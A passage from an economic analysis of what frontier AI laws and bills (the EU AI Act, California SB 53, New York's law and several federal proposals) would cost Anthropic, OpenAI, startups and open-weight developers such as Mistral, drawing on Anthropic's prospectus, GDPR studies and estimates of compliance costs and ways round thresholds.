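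Prices were also falling for other reasons. Nolan reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is more than twice the estimated $247 million cost of a 5% overhead. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, expects OpenAI to set its prices with Anthropic's published margins in mind. In such a market, the overhead would be more likely to slow the fall in prices a little than to make them rise.

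The share of the cost that Anthropic can pass on to customers depends on whether its competitors have the same duty. If every leading developer must run a similar classifier, they all face a higher cost per token, and each can charge more without losing many customers to the others. Anthropic would find it hard to pass on the cost of a duty that applied only to it. Fixed costs, such as audits, are less likely to affect prices in the short run because selling one more token doesn't increase them.

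Anthropic's contracts limit how quickly it can pass on the cost of these duties. Kahn reports that the company has been moving large customers to multi-year deals with minimum spending and discounted token rates. Unless those deals allow price increases to cover new compliance costs, Anthropic would have to absorb the costs until renewal. For subscribers, who pay a fixed monthly fee, it could cut usage allowances instead of raising the price.

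### What investors were told about regulation

The prospectus devotes about 94 pages to risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Much of what the prospectus says about government concerns direct intervention in the business, not the cost of filing reports. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) summarises three examples: the president's February order that federal agencies stop using Claude, the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and the June export restrictions. Anthropic warned that measures like the June restrictions could return.

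The company said that the February order and the Pentagon's designation might cause "material revenue losses", but it gave no dollar figure in the passages that Business Standard quotes. It also warned that the Pentagon dispute might lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. A prospectus lists many risks partly to protect the company from later lawsuits, so these warnings aren't forecasts.

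Anthropic also warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. A liability rule like the one in the SAFE AI Act could therefore expose the company to losses it can't insure. Those losses couldn't be expressed as a steady percentage of revenue. Claims averaging $100 million a year would reduce margin by about 0.15 percentage points at the third quarter's rate of sales, but a single $10 billion claim would be about four times that quarter's adjusted profit.

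Rijo reports that the November amendment added a warning that Anthropic may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of AI having dramatically accelerated progress. This could trigger additional safety rules, possibly enforceable under SB 53. Sacra notes that stronger safeguards can delay releases or limit how customers use a model, so they could slow sales as well as raise expenses.

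As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' returns against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, as the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. This duty gives managers legal room to accept a lower margin for safety, but Mowshowitz thinks the October prospectus played down how much the company would be willing to pay.

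### OpenAI and a less profitable developer

The same overhead would reduce margins more for a developer that earns less revenue per dollar of compute. According to Parekh, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. If serving accounted for half of that spending, a 5% overhead on serving would have reduced Anthropic's margin by 6.3 percentage points in the earlier quarter and 1.2 in the later one.

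Parekh expects OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, to go public in 2027. Its prospectus should then include the compute expense, revenue and serving costs needed to repeat the calculation for OpenAI. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, while Anthropic has concentrated on businesses. ChatGPT's free users bring in little revenue beyond advertising, which OpenAI has been testing, but a classifier that checks every conversation has to process theirs too. A monitoring duty would therefore probably take a larger share of OpenAI's revenue than of Anthropic's if both had the same percentage overhead and similar costs per conversation.

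## How the costs fall on large, small and open-weight developers

Anthropic can spread a fixed cost over about $17 billion in quarterly sales, which few of its competitors can do. The table compares the laws in force with the main proposals, but omits the revoked 2023 order and the vetoed SB 1047.

| Regime | Trigger | Main duty | Main kind of cost | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the parameters | Fixed, partly repeated for each model | Any provider on the EU market, whatever its size |
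| California SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 FLOP, plus $500 million yearly revenue for most duties | Publish and follow a safety framework | Fixed | Large companies; smaller ones have lighter duties |
| New York and Illinois laws (from January 2027) | Same as California | Similar, with a yearly audit in Illinois | Fixed | Same as California |
| California AB 1 (bill) | 10^25 FLOP, plus $100 million yearly research spending | Admit embedded evaluators | Fixed, plus possible delay | Well-funded laboratories, with or without sales |
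| California SB 27 (bill) | 10^25 FLOP and $1 billion yearly research spending | Limit research compute; wait before using new models in research | Lost research | The very largest |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | 10^26 FLOP, then revenue and spending over three years | Submit to outside assessment | Fixed | All report incidents; only the largest need an assessor |
| MONITOR Act (federal bill) | Release of an advanced model | Obtain approval | Delay | Any developer of such a model |
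| SAFE AI Act (federal draft) | Use of a frontier model | Admit government evaluators; accept liability | Legal exposure that grows with use | Frontier developers |
| Anthropic's draft (federal) | 10^25 FLOP | Submit to periodic outside assessment | Fixed | Large companies now, more startups later |

Most of these regimes start with a threshold for training compute, and complying with the laws in force mainly takes staff time. For a small company, the most important difference is whether the law also has a financial threshold. The EU's law doesn't, so a startup whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP has the same four extra duties as Google. The American laws apply most of their duties only to companies with high revenue, and several of the bills use a threshold for research spending.

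New York's original act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act uses revenue instead. A laboratory that had spent $120 million on compute and had no revenue could have been a large developer under the original act, but it isn't one under the amended act.

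### A fixed cost at different sizes

If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.07% of Anthropic's revenue, which is about $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, and 10% of the revenue of a company with $500 million. The $50 million is only an assumption, but any fixed cost would take a share of the smaller company's revenue about 136 times as large.

Published estimates are much lower. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft rules then under negotiation for large models. The group, which wanted strict rules, assumed that a developer would need five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. With an outside evaluation and documentation, the total for a 10^25 FLOP model came to about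 €980,000. A 10^26 FLOP model required 33 times as much investment as a 10^24 FLOP model, but its compliance cost was about 70% higher. The compliance cost therefore fell from 1.34% of the investment for the smaller model to 0.07% for the larger one.

These percentages are low partly because The Future Society assumed that developers buy their chips. At 10^25 FLOP, it estimated compliance costs at 0.42% of the investment, but that amount is about 6% of the $19 million cost of renting chips for one successful run. The estimate also leaves out cybersecurity and incident reporting, and assumes the developer already has people who try to make its models misbehave.

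The figure is higher for the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) reports that the accounting firm PwC found some companies spent more than €10 million a year on compliance. The table applies all three figures to companies of different sizes, at an assumed $1.20 to the euro.

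| Yearly revenue | $1.2 million (The Future Society's estimate for one model) | $12 million (GDPR spending at some companies) | $50 million (assumption) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| $500 million | 0.24% | 2.4% | 10% |
| $20 million | 6% | 60% | 250% |

For the American laws, the only estimates of the hours a developer would spend on compliance come from language models. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) gave several models the June 2025 version of New York's bill. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost at most about $560,000. These estimates are weak evidence, and the legislature has since rewritten the law.

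AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* argues that official estimates may be too low. For a California privacy rule, estimates from two language models put the first-year work at 400 to 580 hours, compared with the state's estimate of 120. Even five times the Commerce Department's estimate for its reporting survey would still be well under $1 million for a large developer, so the $50 million figure is better read as a stress test than as a forecast.

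### Anthropic and a new entrant

Anthropic comes under nearly every regime in the table, but the fixed costs hardly affect it. Delays and limits on research could cost it far more. By the earlier estimates, a 30-day delay that lost it a fifth of a new model's sales would cost $369 million, about seven times the assumed yearly bill.

The pattern is the opposite for a hypothetical startup with $20 million in yearly revenue that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of about $21 million in chip rental. It has no duties under the three state laws or the FRONTIER Act, because their threshold is nine times higher. If it sells the model in Europe, it has the same extra duties as Anthropic. Meeting them would cost about 6% of its yearly revenue on The Future Society's estimate, and probably more because it has to build its testing and security from nothing. The maximum fine of €15 million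 is nearly a year's revenue.

The startup can reduce its compliance costs by arguing that its model is well behind the best and by borrowing from the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires larger companies to publish. It has less control over delay. If it spends $3 million a month and can't sell the model until its tests are finished, two extra months of testing cost $6 million, five times the estimated cost of the compliance work.

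Medium-sized companies may bear the heaviest burden. Using US data for 2002 to 2014, Trebbi and Zhang found that the share of the wage bill spent on regulatory compliance was about 40% larger at firms with about 500 employees than at small or large firms. Exemptions could produce this pattern, since a growing company loses them before it is big enough to spread the cost. Under SB 53, a company loses its exemption from most of the duties at once, when its revenue reaches $500 million.

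### Developers that release their parameters

Mistral, the French developer, lets anyone download the parameters of many of its models. Suppose its next open-weight model takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that a tenth of the model's use is on Mistral's own service and the rest is on other people's machines.

TechRepublic points out that an open-weight model above the compute threshold loses its exemption from most of the EU's paperwork and also needs safety tests and red-teaming. Crossing the threshold therefore adds more work for an open-weight developer than for a closed one, which already had to write the documents.

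Monitoring costs Mistral less because it can't see most of the use of its models. It can run a safeguard classifier on its own service, but for the other nine-tenths of use it has to rely on public reports, information from cloud companies, and its own tests of popular modified versions. This work takes staff but very little compute. Mistral also no longer has to guard the parameters from theft once it has published them.

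Mistral's revenue is smaller too. If all use of the model were worth $1 billion a year and Mistral sold only a tenth of it, a fixed cost of $1.2 million would be 1.2% of its revenue from the model, compared with 0.12% for a closed developer that sold all of it.

The gap is widest when a test finds a dangerous ability. A closed developer can put a classifier in front of the model, for perhaps 1% more compute, and start selling. Mistral can't rely on a classifier for downloaded copies, because users can delete it. It would have to keep the parameters private or remove the ability from the model itself, for example by filtering the training data and training again. Another full run would cost about $57 million in chip rental. Keeping the parameters private and selling access would be cheaper, but it would make Mistral a closed developer for that model.

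Emergency powers and liability rules also pose a problem for open-weight developers, who don't control the copies other people run. If the European Commission ordered a recall, Mistral could shut down its own service and stop new downloads, but copies already on other machines would keep working. Under the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, a closed developer could add the expected cost of claims to its prices. If the rule also covered copies that strangers run, Mistral couldn't pass on most of that cost, because the people running those copies wouldn't be its customers.

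Cloud companies could monitor the copies they host, but American law gives them little reason to. Companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A host can therefore sell access to Mistral's model without running a classifier. If Mistral runs one that adds 5% to its serving compute, it is at a disadvantage when selling access to the same model.

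A research compute cap like SB 27's restricts developers with few customers the most. It would restrict a very large open-weight developer in the same way, because the compute other people use to run its models doesn't count toward its total. Suppose a company uses 80 units of compute for research and 20 for its own customers. If the cap is 20% of total compute, it could use only 20 units for research. If it also served the users who run its models elsewhere, and they needed another 180 units, it could use 56. The cap would therefore give developers a reason to keep their models closed.

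### Do thresholds protect incumbents?

*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, compares AI regulation with that of American aviation, where companies won control of the Civil Aeronautics Board and the board approved no new major airline in 40 years. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, argues that many state AI bills burden even small developers with no ties to the state. a16z has a stake in the question because it invests in startups.

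Belfield (2024) argues the opposite in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Only a few companies could afford a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year, so a compute threshold would not affect other developers. For the companies above it, compliance would be a small part of the cost of development. Belfield assumed that compute would remain the main source of progress and accepted that large algorithmic improvements would weaken the argument. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that such improvements have occurred.

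The airline comparison fits a licensing system such as the MONITOR Act, because the aviation board decided who could enter the market. An established company with staff who know the regulator would probably get approval faster than a newcomer. The comparison fits SB 53 poorly, since that law requires no permission and spares newcomers most of the work. The charge of favoring established companies is stronger against the EU's threshold, which applies regardless of a company's size.

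### What happened after the EU's privacy law

The GDPR offers a partial test, because it put similar duties on companies of very different sizes. Chen and colleagues compared companies in 61 countries before and after 2018, according to how much of their industry's output went to the EU. At companies exposed to the law, profits fell by 8% on average and sales by 2%. The researchers concluded that the harm came mainly from higher costs, since sales fell much less than profits. Profits at small technology companies fell by almost twice the average percentage, while large technology companies showed no significant loss.

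The effect on market concentration was less lasting. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, hosting and similar services. A week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the sites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, especially Google and Facebook, and concentration rose by 17%. By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its old level, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. The short-run figures are more reliable, because websites' use of suppliers was already growing before the law.

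Other studies also give mixed results. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that weekly visits to 6,387 websites fell 5% after three months and 10% after 18 months, with the losses concentrated among the smallest sites. Yet nearly a quarter of the sites gained visitors. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found very little change in the concentration of companies that track users in mobile apps.

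*Economic research on privacy regulation*, Johnson's (2023) review of this research, concludes that the GDPR did more harm to smaller firms and slowed the entry of new ones. Johnson explains that the size of the effect is uncertain because the law reached so many companies outside Europe that researchers struggle to find an unaffected comparison group, and because regulators enforced it unevenly.

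This evidence applies best to AI developers above the EU's threshold, who face similar fixed costs whatever their size. It is less relevant to the state laws, which exempt smaller companies from most of the duties. The GDPR also restricted the use of personal data, which many companies depend on for advertising, so some of the lost profit came from restrictions that a law on testing and reporting doesn't impose.

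An AI law could still hurt companies that it exempts. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have kept the large suppliers because those suppliers seemed legally safer. A bank choosing an AI developer might likewise prefer one with an audited safety framework. A startup below the threshold might then have to pay for an audit that the law doesn't require.

### Ways round the cost

Developers have a strong incentive to stay below a compute threshold only when their planned training would slightly exceed it. A developer that planned 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and stopped at 9.9 × 10^24 would give up a tenth of its compute. With algorithmic efficiency improving sixfold a year, it could make up the difference in about three weeks. Under the EU's rules, however, it could then add only 10^23 FLOP of further training before the model crossed the threshold. A developer that planned 2 × 10^25 FLOP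 would have to give up half its compute, or more than four months of progress, and few companies would do that to save about $1 million.

A developer may keep a model's total compute low to save money rather than to avoid the law. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, but halving a 10^26 FLOP run saves about $95 million in chip rental, far more than SB 53's paperwork is likely to cost.

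Avoiding a revenue test is more expensive. A company that keeps 85 cents of each dollar of sales after serving costs, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, loses $1.2 million by turning away $1.4 million of sales. If compliance costs $1.2 million, staying under SB 53's $500 million line would save money only for a company that would otherwise exceed it by less than about $1.4 million. Splitting the business wouldn't help, because SB 53 adds together the revenues of companies under common control.

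Anyone with a customer account can attempt distillation. As Toner (2026) explained in Senate testimony, it can be as simple as prompting one model and training another on the answers. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, so 10 billion tokens cost $500,000. The EU counts the compute used to generate private training data toward its threshold, but this adds little to the total. If the teacher model had 200 billion active parameters, an illustrative figure, generating those tokens would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.04% of the threshold.

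It is less certain how much ability the student model gains. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that competitors can acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. Anthropic sells the models that these competitors copy, so it has reason to stress the threat. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, calls the size of the effect "unclear and disputed", because another model's answers can interact unpredictably with a developer's own training data. Copying a rival's model this way also breaks the rival's terms of service. A developer that distils its own larger model doesn't break anyone's terms, but training the larger model may already have brought it under the law.

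Developers have the most reason to outsource research under SB 27. Lifland and colleagues fear it would let startups do AI research for the largest developers. A developer has less reason to outsource under the other regimes. It would have to share its training methods with a contractor, and those are worth far more than an audit costs.

Moving abroad does little to avoid duties that depend on where a company sells. The EU's rules cover providers based anywhere, and New York's law applies to developers that make their models available in the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. To avoid the duties, a company has to give up its customers in those places. If the startup with $20 million in revenue earned 10% of it in Europe, leaving that market would risk $2 million of sales to save $1.2 million, so it would probably stay. If it earned 2% there, it would risk only $400,000 and might leave.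 Anthropic has too many European customers to consider leaving over a fixed cost of that size.

Experience with the GDPR offers some support for this reasoning. Johnson reports that foreign firms serving EU consumers sometimes complied more fully than European firms, perhaps because the fines depend on worldwide revenue. Some companies applied the same privacy practices everywhere because that was cheaper than running two systems.

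SB 27 gives developers a stronger reason to move because it restricts research, which doesn't have to be done near customers. A developer might shift its experiments to another state or country and keep selling in California. The bill's effect would then depend on whether California could limit research done elsewhere. Companies would probably challenge any such limit in court by arguing, as a16z does against state AI laws in general, that the US Constitution bars states from placing excessive burdens on interstate commerce.
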